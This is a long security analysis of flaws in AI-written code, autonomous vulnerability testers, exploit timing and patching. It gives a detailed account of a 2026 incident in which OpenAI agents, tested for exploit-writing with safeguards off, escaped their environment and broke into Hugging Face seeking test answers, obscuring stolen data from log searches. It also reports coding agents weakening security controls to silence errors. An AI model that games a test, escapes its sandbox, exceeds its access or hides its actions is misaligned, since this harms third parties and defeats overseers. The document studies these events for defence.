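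Controlled tests have had similar results. The security company Tenzai had five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each build the same three applications, and found 69 flaws in the 15 results. None had an exploitable SQL injection, but faulty authorisation on APIs was among the most common problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. Four of the five agents wrote code that let a customer order a negative quantity, because the prompt had not said that quantities must be positive. One possible explanation, from an AppSec Day Israel talk abstract, is that agents do well against types of flaw that have well-defined built-in protections, such as database commands that keep data separate from instructions. This is a good argument for web frameworks that require a policy, because they make authorisation a built-in protection too.

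Deng and colleagues did find injection flaws in 54% of their applications. Their category is broader, and their applications had gone through many rounds of changes by users who were often not programmers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Other studies cover security in general. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven popular models. All of them produced vulnerable code, and most of the flaws were rated critical or high. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 tasks on which human developers had once made a security mistake, and more than 70% of the working code contained exploitable flaws. The agent that produced working code most often, SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Because the tasks were chosen for their security pitfalls, the rate of flaws in everyday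 work should be lower. The model is also several generations old now.

### Applications that went live without authorisation

Many applications built with Lovable let the user's browser talk almost directly to a database. Their only protection is row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each caller may read or change. A vulnerability record from May 2025, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes rules so weak that anyone could, without logging in, read or write the tables of sites made with Lovable. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

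The problem was still there in November 2026. Crissy Field found retrievable email addresses on 7,403 Lovable sites (Dobler, 2026, *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*). Researchers analysed 159,041 Lovable applications and found about 4,000 that leaked private data, including passport scans and more than 200,000 private messages (Ganglani, 2026, *Lovable AI Data Leak*). That is 2.5%, far below the 64% in the study by Deng and colleagues, but the 2.5% counts only applications that were actually leaking such data, while the 64% includes flaws that only a logged-in user could exploit.

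Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best-known single case. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change everything in Moltbook's database, including 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*. Anyone could have posted as any agent on the site. A matrix with only its anonymous column filled in would have caught this flaw and most of the Lovable cases.

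### Whether instructions and reviews reduce the flaws

Deng and colleagues also tested what helps prevent these flaws. They picked 70 of them, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent redo the same task three times under each of eight set-ups. The prompts never mentioned the specific security rule. The table shows how often the flaws came back.

| Set-up | Flaw returned |
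|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt (baseline) | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Baseline plus a request to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Baseline plus a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Baseline plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Security instructions and brief mentions of production each more than halved the rate. Asking the agent to check its own work made almost no difference. The detailed prompt produced the worst results, apparently because the agent followed it more literally and used less of its own judgement. A detailed specification that leaves out the authorisation rules may therefore be worse than a vague one. In a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning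 or comment.

These rates measure how often an agent repeats a known flaw, not the share of new code that is insecure. Other results on prompting are less encouraging. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the request did not solve the problem, and *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) cites earlier studies in which security prompts failed to remove flaws consistently. People respond to instructions similarly. Braz and colleagues describe an experiment with 40 computer science students in which nobody stored passwords securely unless the task asked for a secure solution. Of the 20 who were asked, 12 achieved some level of security.

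Given ABSENTIA's findings, a separate reviewing agent is more promising than self-review, but Deng and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. A supplier can also give the coding agent the authorisation matrix, run the tests after each change and send back the failures. The agent must not be able to edit the expected answers. In 100 of the 1,186 flaws, an agent had made an error message disappear by weakening a security control, and changing an expected answer from "refuse" to "allow" would be an even easier way to make a test pass.

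The June 2026 edition of Australia's Information Security Manual now applies its rules for "software developers" to AI as well as people, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. One new rule bars developers who lack the security knowledge their task requires, but the manual doesn't explain how to assess an AI's knowledge. Approving a model by name would be a poor method, because in the replay experiment the same model reintroduced between 11% and 46% of the flaws depending on its prompt. A supplier therefore has to test the model together with the instructions its developers use.

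## Finding and repairing flaws before they are exploited

Some flaws get past every test before release, and most suppliers also run older code that nobody tested for missing permission checks. The code's owner has to find and repair these flaws in the live system before an agent exploits them while carrying out a task.

### Where the time goes

To repair a flaw, somebody has to find it, confirm that it is real, write and test a fix, release the fix, and install it on every server that runs the software. Which step takes longest depends mostly on whether other organisations run the same code.

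Thousands of organisations may run the same program, such as the programming language PHP or the Langflow tool that Unit 42's attacker searched for. When its maintainers repair a flaw, they publish a patch and a notice, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Organisations learn from the notice what to install, but attackers read it too, and can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Each organisation then stays exposed until someone patches its servers.

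A missing ownership check in a gym supplier's own code usually gets no CVE number, no public notice and no patch from anyone else, and the supplier may run the flawed code for years without knowing. Nearly all the delay comes before discovery, because once the supplier knows about the flaw, it can protect every gym at once by updating its own servers, which can be very quick. In the Melbourne case, the only known notice was the email that Bird's agent drafted, so a supplier needs a published address for such reports and someone to read them.

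### Testing a suspicion with two accounts

A testing agent will find many operations that look suspicious, such as a cancel operation that accepts any booking number. To confirm a flaw, the agent has to use one account to try the operation on a record that belongs to another. Bird's agent tried it on a stranger's booking, but a careful tester uses two accounts of its own so that nobody else loses a booking.

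To check whether one user can cancel another's booking, a tester can use two accounts, A and B. The tester logs in as B, books a place and cancels it to confirm that the cancellation request works. The tester then makes a new booking as B, logs in as A and sends the same cancellation request for B's new booking. The server's reply to A isn't enough evidence of whether the booking was cancelled, so the tester logs back in as B to check.

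| Reply to A | B's booking afterwards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Gone | The check is missing |
| Success | Still there | The reply is misleading, but A changed nothing |
| Refusal | Gone | The check is missing or runs too late |
| Refusal | Still there | The server enforced the rule for this request |

If the suspected flaw exposes data, the tester can put an unusual word in B's record and look for it in the reply to A.

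Even a "confirmed" flaw may be a false alarm. If A and B share a family membership, the gym may want each to be able to cancel for the other. The tester should choose unconnected accounts and compare the result with the gym's stated rules. Where one program serves many gyms, it's worth repeating the test with accounts at different gyms, since a developer may have enforced the separation between members but not between gyms, or the reverse.

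An agent used to find flaws also needs limits, because agents in Anthropic's and AISI's evaluations reached real systems. The safest arrangement is to have it test a copy of the software filled with invented records, on a network where it can reach only that copy.

### What autonomous testers have found

Wiz, a cloud security company, sells an autonomous tester called Red Agent. Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* reports over 17,000 unique findings in about 1,000 environments during one month. More than 5,500 were high or critical severity, and 54% of all findings involved broken access control. That category also includes default passwords and ways around the login, so missing ownership checks like the gym's make up a smaller, unknown share.

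Wiz counted the findings itself and does not publish the share that are false. But the average is 17 findings per environment, which a developer could read in about four hours at 15 minutes each. That would be worthwhile even if half of them were wrong.

Wiz doesn't publish its costs either, but its reported token use allows a rough estimate. When Wiz put Red Agent on general sale, it reported that on the product's busiest day it scanned 350,000 assets and processed 480 billion tokens, or about 1.4 million tokens per asset. At roughly $1 per million tokens, the rate in Heelan's exploit-writing tests, that would cost about $1.40 per asset and $480,000 for the day, though Wiz may well pay less.

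One of its published examples closely resembles the gym case. An airline's GraphQL API identified its callers but didn't check what they were allowed to do. Red Agent went through consecutive record numbers and reached two years of passengers' personal data, along with controls for changing their flight bookings. Two test passengers would have been enough to prove the flaw without opening a real passenger's record.

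XBOW sells a similar tester, which has had more outside scrutiny. In 2025 it reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Those companies judged XBOW's reports, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so the ranking doesn't show how many false findings the system produces without human help.

Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser for flaws with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found in this search, and that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor, because Mozilla's notice credited Claude with only three CVE numbers.

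Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* later showed this guess was wrong. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It groups internally found flaws under shared CVE numbers, and in this release three CVE numbers covered 316 of them. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash, without building an attack. An attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

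Mozilla had tried AI code audits before and abandoned them as impractical because too many findings were false. In the new system, the agent writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and a separate tool detects any memory error the test triggers. This works well for a browser because a memory error is a flaw in any program. A gym's booking system doesn't crash when one user cancels a stranger's booking, so testing for that flaw requires two accounts and the gym's rules about who may cancel.

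Mozilla does not say how much the search cost, but more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It also found that the agent had repeatedly tried one way out of the browser's sandbox (the barrier around code from websites) and failed, because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing its flaws one by one. A supplier benefits in the same way when it moves ownership checks into a shared database command.

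Wiz and Mozilla cannot say how many flaws their agents missed, but academic researchers can count misses by testing agents on known flaws. ABSENTIA, the agent system that Duarte and colleagues tested, missed 11 of 30 access-control flaws. If such a tool finds no flaws, the owner should therefore still assume that some remain.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

*2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation*, Garrity's report for VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, covers 159 flaws for which somebody first reported an attack that quarter. Attackers exploited 45 of these, or 28.3%, within 24 hours of disclosure. The percentage excludes the far larger number of flaws that nobody had seen attackers use, but articles on patching often state that attackers exploit 28.3% of flaws within 24 hours. The Hacker News (2025) helped to spread the figure by quoting the report.

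VulnCheck's later reports use nearly the same measure, the share of known exploited flaws with evidence of an attack on or before the day the CVE was published.

| Period | Known exploited flaws | Share exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | 23.6% |
| 2025 | 884 | 29.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 23.4% |

The first two rows come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* and the last from his *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. In the newer report, the number of newly exploited flaws equals 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in the same half-year. Multiplying that by 23.4% gives about 0.33%, so attackers had used roughly one new flaw in 300 by the day it was published.

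The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* repeats the mistake by omitting the word "exploited" before "flaws". In the article, Garrity cautions that some maintainers publish a notice first and get a CVE number only after attacks begin, so owners in those cases had more warning than the figures suggest.

Although the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell to 23.4%, the share exploited within about a month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that the share first attacked between one and 31 days after publication rose from 9% to 15%. Monthly patching would have been too late for the first attack on 39% of these flaws, and patching on the day of publication would still have been too late for 23%. The first recorded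 attack usually hits somebody else, though, so fast patching protects more owners than these numbers imply.

Published medians for time-to-exploit differ widely. VulnCheck's fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports that the median from Rapid7, another security company, was 5.0 days for 2025, down from 8.5. Rapid7 measured the time until a flaw joined CISA's list of exploited flaws, and its figures appear to cover only new flaws of high or critical severity. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use, and 11% of its 2026 cases were more than four years old. Rapid7's median is the better guide for an owner deciding how quickly to install a patch for a serious new flaw.

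AI has greatly increased the number of flaws found, but VulnCheck's data to June 2026 show no matching rise in attacks. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped. His data end before the autumn campaigns, including the one in which agents entered 78 organisations through PaperCut within an hour. They also exclude attacks on flaws in an organisation's own code, because those flaws have no CVE numbers.

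### PraisonAI's first four hours

PraisonAI is an open-source program for running teams of AI agents. Its older API server came with authentication switched off in the code, so anyone could use one endpoint to list the owner's agents and another to start their workflow.

A notice of the flaw appeared on GitHub at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, a scanner requested the list of agents from a server that the security company Sysdig uses to watch for attacks at 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later. In Melbourne, the notice appeared at 11:56 pm and the request came at 3:40 am.

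The scanner confirmed it could get in without logging in, but it didn't start the workflow. Clark thinks it was checking which servers were vulnerable so that other tools could return later. It made two passes of about 70 requests, each lasting roughly 50 seconds, and behaved like a packaged scanner rather than someone exploring. The case is good evidence of how quickly automated scanning follows a notice, but it doesn't involve an AI agent or a theft.

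Users might not have been able to update immediately. Version 4.6.34 fixed the flaw, but Clark found that 4.6.33 was still the newest version in the public package index when the notice appeared. The application's own logs wouldn't have helped either, because with authentication off, a stranger's request looked like a legitimate one. The harm depended on what the owner had allowed the workflow to do, and could range from a bill for AI models to changed files.

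Rapid7 found that disclosures of missing-authentication flaws rose 247% in a year. A framework that won't start a server until every endpoint declares who may call it would have blocked PraisonAI's server at startup, before any scanner reached it.

### PHP's emergency fixes

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to help turn such bugs into working attacks, later called PHP2Shell, that could take over a server without logging in.

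*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains the more serious of the two flaws. When a request exceeded its memory limit, PHP stopped mid-operation, sometimes leaving a half-built record that later code treated as complete. The repair changed 390 files because much of PHP depended on the old behaviour.

| Step | Ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
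| Recognising that the bugs were dangerous | 27 August 2026, when the PHP team opened an advisory | About two years |
| Writing a fix | 25 September | 29 days |
| Revising and testing it | 18 October | 23 days |
| Releasing it | 21 October | 3 days |
| Installing it | Different for each owner | Hours to never |

The team planned to release the patch on Thursday, 22 October, but released it a day early because screenshots of the attack tool and the private advisory leaked on the 20th. At least one outsider seems to have known about the flaw before the leak, because Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

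The most widely repeated stopgap after the leak was inadequate because it switched off a setting involved only in the less serious flaw. For the more serious one, the PHP team first recommended removing the memory limit, a counterintuitive precaution that Daubois found in none of the public write-ups he read. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators trying to install the patch lost that day to basic questions, such as whether any of their servers used PHP, which source had the new version and whether the update had worked.

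Attackers tried the flaws but apparently had little success. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attempts from nine network addresses over 48 hours, the earliest about 16 hours before the patch. Its decoys couldn't be broken into, so they could only measure interest. The following week, the security practitioner Sanabria noted successful attacks on other decoys but had seen no evidence of a real breach. He believed that none of the public attack code worked and that the companies with working code had kept it private.

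Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks might be due to quick patching or to how hard the flaws were to exploit, and nobody can separate the two effects. On 21 October, several companies had confirmed a working attack and owners could not know that criminals would fail to copy it, so patching that day was right. Many had to stay alert afterwards. A third flaw followed within days, and Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that another reopened the attack path in late November.

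### Choosing a response

The fastest response is often to put a filter in front of the server that rejects requests matching a pattern, so the owner doesn't have to change the program. For PraisonAI, a filter could reject every request to the two endpoints that came without a credential. It should also check that the credential is valid, because an attacker could make one up. For PHP, sites that didn't accept file uploads could block the type of request that carries them, while limits on request size stopped only some versions of the attack. A filter can't repair the gym's flaw, because it has the booking number but no record of whose booking it is.

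When a patch exists, automatic updates can install it without waiting for the owner to act. ASD (2026) urges organisations to patch promptly and reports that researchers have reproduced many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws with cheap, freely available models. CISA recommends patching the riskiest flaws within as little as three days.

A faulty update can do as much damage as some intruders. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. The update contained new data for detecting intruders rather than a repair for a flaw, but it reached customers as quickly as an urgent patch would. CrowdStrike had not released it in stages, and began doing so with such updates afterwards. The outage is a good reason to patch in stages,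 though it doesn't show that patching quickly is a mistake.

Suppose a supplier with 500 gyms installs a patch for five of them, waits an hour, installs it for 50 more, waits another hour and then does the rest. This takes a little over two hours, less time than the PraisonAI scanner took to arrive. If the patch breaks booking straight away, only five gyms are affected, but a fault that appears only during monthly billing would still reach all 500. Going back to the old version also brings back the flaw, so the supplier should have a filter ready before doing so.

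AI can write some patches within minutes, and Wiz already pairs Red Agent with a second agent that suggests repairs. A missing ownership check is well suited to this because the repair may be a single line. But the agent may hide the symptom without repairing the cause, much as coding agents in Deng and colleagues' study weakened security controls to get rid of error messages. Before releasing such a patch, the supplier should repeat the two-account test and run the full authorisation matrix, which also shows whether receptionists can still cancel for members who phone in. At Mozilla, people wrote and reviewed the patches for flaws that a model had found.

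An owner can also withdraw the service until a repair is ready. Taking a whole site offline is expensive, but a gym's supplier can usually switch off only the cancel operation, ask members to phone the front desk instead, and leave the timetable and new bookings running. This takes minutes, needs no patch and works even against flaws that no filter can detect. While the operation is off, the supplier can search its logs for earlier cancellations by people who didn't own the booking. If it kept the cancelled records, it can restore the bookings of the members affected.

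## How the controls performed together: the Hugging Face intrusion and simulated networks

In July 2026, AI agents got deep into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, by combining weaknesses in many of its systems over one weekend. The intrusion therefore tested most of the controls described so far at once, and it is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, and OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, published its own technical report.

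The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must write working attacks on software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products for the test. The agents got out of the test environment through flaws in a shared internal service, guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers, and searched for them there.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's summary, which counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. This count is a minimum because it includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, mostly from logs the agents had left on a third party's server. It also includes two days of preparation outside Hugging Face. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*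 (2026), lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day.

### From an uploaded file to administrator rights

Hugging Face runs workers that process the datasets its users upload. Each dataset's configuration specifies which files the worker reads, and a list of approved web addresses limits where the worker may fetch them from. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that this list blocked every forbidden address the agents tried. The agents then uploaded a configuration that named files on the worker itself. The list didn't cover those files, so the worker returned its own settings, including passwords.

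The agents uploaded the dataset as ordinary users, with credentials that real users had left exposed in public. Users are meant to upload datasets to the platform, so a permission check would have allowed the upload. The mistake was to let a stranger's file control what a program with access to passwords would read.

| Time on 11 July (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | Got a worker to return its settings and passwords |
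| 16:07 | Ran their first command on a worker |
| 19:53 | Took full control of the server under a worker |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database with a password from the settings |
| 20:23 | Began reading stored secrets, including an object with 136 keys |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network with one of those keys |
| 22:43 | Gained administrator rights over two groups of servers |

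The first two times come from OpenAI, and the others come from noze's and Delinea's readings of Hugging Face's timeline. The agents took more than 11 hours to go from reading a file to running a command. The remaining steps took less than seven hours, although OpenAI places the last one nearer to midnight.

### One object with 136 keys

The way Hugging Face had set up its clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one, let the agents get far beyond the first server. A storage component had permission to start programs anywhere in its cluster, and the agents issued themselves tokens in that component's name. They then read the cluster's stored secrets, one of which held 136 keys.

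The agents did most of the damage with two of the keys. One gave them access to the company's private network, where Delinea counts 181 enrolments of devices under the agents' control. The other belonged to a tool that manages access to the clusters. Hugging Face had given that tool a single identity with administrator rights and used it for many clusters. In the company's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". OpenAI describes only administrator-level access to one cluster and, in another, a program with full access to the server it ran on. Hugging Face's version is probably more complete because the company has the clusters' records.

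Splitting the object into 136 smaller ones would have helped only if different identities could read different ones. If the storage component's tokens could open them all, the agents would have needed 136 reads instead of one, which would not have slowed them much at the pace they were working.

The shared store also explains why several layers of defence gave way at once. Suppose an owner has three barriers, each of which stops nine intruders in ten (an invented figure). If the barriers fail independently, an intruder passes all three with a probability of

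*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

or one in 1,000. If the keys to the second and third barriers lie behind the first, anyone who passes the first passes them all, and the probability is one in ten. Hugging Face's private network was supposed to protect its source code even from someone with a valid login to the code repositories. The agents found keys to both the network and the repositories among the cluster's secrets.

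### What the agents took

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code. They also collected credentials for cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services. Hugging Face had to replace the affected credentials and rebuild the servers the agents had taken over.

Customers lost much less. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. It found no access to other customer content and no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform. According to noze, its published software still matched the expected digital fingerprints, and the agents had read one internal database but not changed it.

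Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "no bulk extraction appeared in the reviewed logs" does not mean that nothing left the environment. According to OpenAI's report, the logs that showed no bulk extraction concerned the internal database, but OpenAI's timeline records large-scale copying from Hugging Face's cloud environment on 13 July.

The two companies' evidence also differs on forged tokens. The agents had obtained a key that Hugging Face uses to sign identity tokens. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, writes that investigators saw forged tokens used only to read the agents' own datasets. OpenAI describes a forged token that downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Hugging Face could see what reached its servers, while OpenAI could see what its agents had done, so an owner with only its own logs will probably miss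 some of the harm.

### Which controls held

A control deserves credit only for stopping something an intruder tried. By that standard, Hugging Face's controls prevented less than the limited harm to customers suggests.

The approved-address list worked, but the agents found a way to read files without going through it. Least-privilege permissions within the cluster also worked in at least one case. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server and its worker. When it tried to list the rest of the cluster and read the stored secrets, the cluster denied the requests. Other agents, however, had found an identity with wider permissions.

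The agents used a stolen credential to change a private source repository and propose the change as a draft. The draft was closed without being merged, released or deployed, but opening it had already caused the automated build system to run code the agents had written. Review before merging protects the software's users but leaves the build system exposed unless the owner also restricts what a draft can run.

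The agents also obtained credentials for production databases and mapped the databases' network addresses, but Delinea reports that they entered only the internal database. Segmentation could explain this, or the agents may have made little effort to enter databases that were unlikely to hold test answers.

The failures are easier to establish:

| What failed | What would have stopped that step |
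|---|---|
| A worker's settings held a database password with no expiry date | A narrower credential; a short-lived one would only have delayed agents who controlled the worker |
| Workers could ask the cloud provider for their server's own credentials | Blocking that request, which Hugging Face has since done |
| The cluster accepted programs that take full control of their server | A rule that refuses them; Hugging Face has since tightened its rules |
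| A storage component could start programs anywhere in the cluster | A role limited to what storage needs |
| One identity had administrator rights over many clusters | A separate, limited identity for each cluster |
| A program could read the key that signs identity tokens | A signing service that never releases the key |

Most of these remedies require more staff time than money. Delinea, which sells identity software, says that blocking workers' access to the server's credentials is the most valuable change and requires no purchase.

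### Restraint that no control imposed

Detection may have ended the intrusion, but authorisation only partly explains why the damage was limited. Delinea reports that the agents sent every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, the step that Bird's agent skipped at the gym. A dry run deletes nothing even if the caller has full permission, so these requests can't show that access control prevented any deletion. It usually tells the caller whether the real request would succeed, which also makes it a good way to learn what a stolen credential allows.

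The agents wanted test answers, and most of what they left alone would not have helped them get any. An intruder who had administrator rights over several clusters and wanted a ransom, or wanted to cause damage, could have shut down the programs running there. Permissions narrowed the agents' options, as the refused requests show, but the agents' goal probably did more to limit the harm, and owners can't count on the next intruder's goal being as harmless.

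### An alert without a responder

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI triage flagged the intrusion by connecting signals from different systems. But the alert's severity was too low to bring people in quickly. noze describes the failure slightly differently, writing that the signals were never combined into one picture during the attack.

Several common alarms had little to detect. The agents mostly presented valid credentials in the normal way, so a monitor for failed logins would have detected almost nothing. The credentials came from unusual places, but Delinea found that nothing along the path checked their origin. The agents also sent their instructions and stolen data through reputable public websites, including Hugging Face itself, that a filter for suspicious sites would allow.

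The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after staff had cut the agents' network access and more than 57 hours after a worker first returned its passwords. The agents had copied the 731-megabyte test file to OpenAI's systems by Sunday evening and the source code early on Monday. OpenAI concludes that the agents completed their objectives. Detection ended the intrusion and may have prevented further harm, but it came too late to stop the agents from copying the test file and source code.

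The timeline also shows how quickly a responder would have had to act. The agents took full control of a server at 19:53 on Saturday and began reading the stored secrets 30 minutes later. Cutting off that server within half an hour would have protected the 136 keys. Doing so within an hour and a half would still have kept the agents out of the private network, and doing so within two hours and 50 minutes would have protected the other clusters. A rule blocking the program that gave the agents control would have worked without a responder. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

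OpenAI had the same trouble acting on alerts. On 27 June its monitoring flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Their decision is understandable, because the test was expected to produce this kind of activity, which made the alert easy to dismiss. But the agents kept running, and two weeks later they broke into Hugging Face.

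On Sunday 19 July, another alert came at 12:03 UTC about unusual activity by an internal service's identity. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has better security staff than nearly any booking company, but its agents still moved much faster than the staff responded.

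OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This applies deny by default to alarms, and it will interrupt some harmless work. If both steps had taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would still have come too late to protect Hugging Face's 136 keys, but early enough to keep the agents off its private network.

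OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this judgement in hindsight, after studying the attack. Endpoint owners cannot use this kind of monitoring themselves, because only whoever runs the agent can read its reasoning.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After containing the intrusion, Hugging Face had to establish which credentials the agents had seen. The agents had cut their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by working out the scrambling method and reversing it. Replacing only the credentials found in the first search would have left three in four of the stolen ones working. It is safer after such an intrusion to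 replace every credential within the agents' reach, and Hugging Face began a wider replacement as a precaution.

Reviewing so many actions by hand was impractical. After the commercial models refused the job, staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Running it on Hugging Face's own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from going to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. A small supplier without the hardware for such a model would probably need an incident-response firm to do the analysis.

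One weakness of the published record is that Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator, each have a reputation to protect. However, their accounts agree on the main events, which neither could easily have invented alone. OpenAI also asked the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour.

### Hardened networks without defenders

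Because Hugging Face's systems had so many known gaps, the intrusion can't show how a carefully hardened network would have fared. AISI, the UK institute, builds simulated company networks that help to answer that question. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier networks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. That network had no active defences.

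In April 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote that segmentation often stopped a frontier model. "Often" allows for failures, and more capable models have appeared since. Segmentation that only slows a model down is still useful because it gives defenders time to respond.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and AISI expected it to resist attack for some time. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the designers had modelled the likely threats, reviewed the security of the design and left no intentional way in.

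GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. If the true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to AISI's announcement.

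The conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. A set-up error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network.

The absence of defenders matters most when applying the results to real networks. AISI acknowledges that its test networks in general lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model can therefore scan every server and try every password without consequences. In a monitored network, the same behaviour could get it cut off in the first hour. A more cautious model might avoid that but would take longer, and even the fastest run lasted long enough for an on-call team to respond.

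| | Hugging Face | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Several known gaps | Hardened, with no planted route |
| People defending it | Yes, but alerted late | None |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Outcome | Agents reached their goal | Models succeeded in all 23 completed runs |

Neither case combined a hardened network with defenders who reacted quickly. A useful test would put a monitoring team on Zero Energy and count how many runs the model completed before the team cut it off. The team would also have to handle a normal amount of innocent traffic, since people who know an attack is coming will catch more than people with 200 false alerts to read.

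Results against other targets are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, Elite. Very well-built systems can evidently still resist these models, though few companies run systems of that quality.

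### Whether established controls are enough

Security practitioners disagree about what these events mean for defenders. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) treats the July intrusion as an operational failure. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to one shared component with a network connection. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will break a sandbox and have added more barriers behind it. The SANS Internet Storm Center similarly concludes that the lasting lessons predate the incident.

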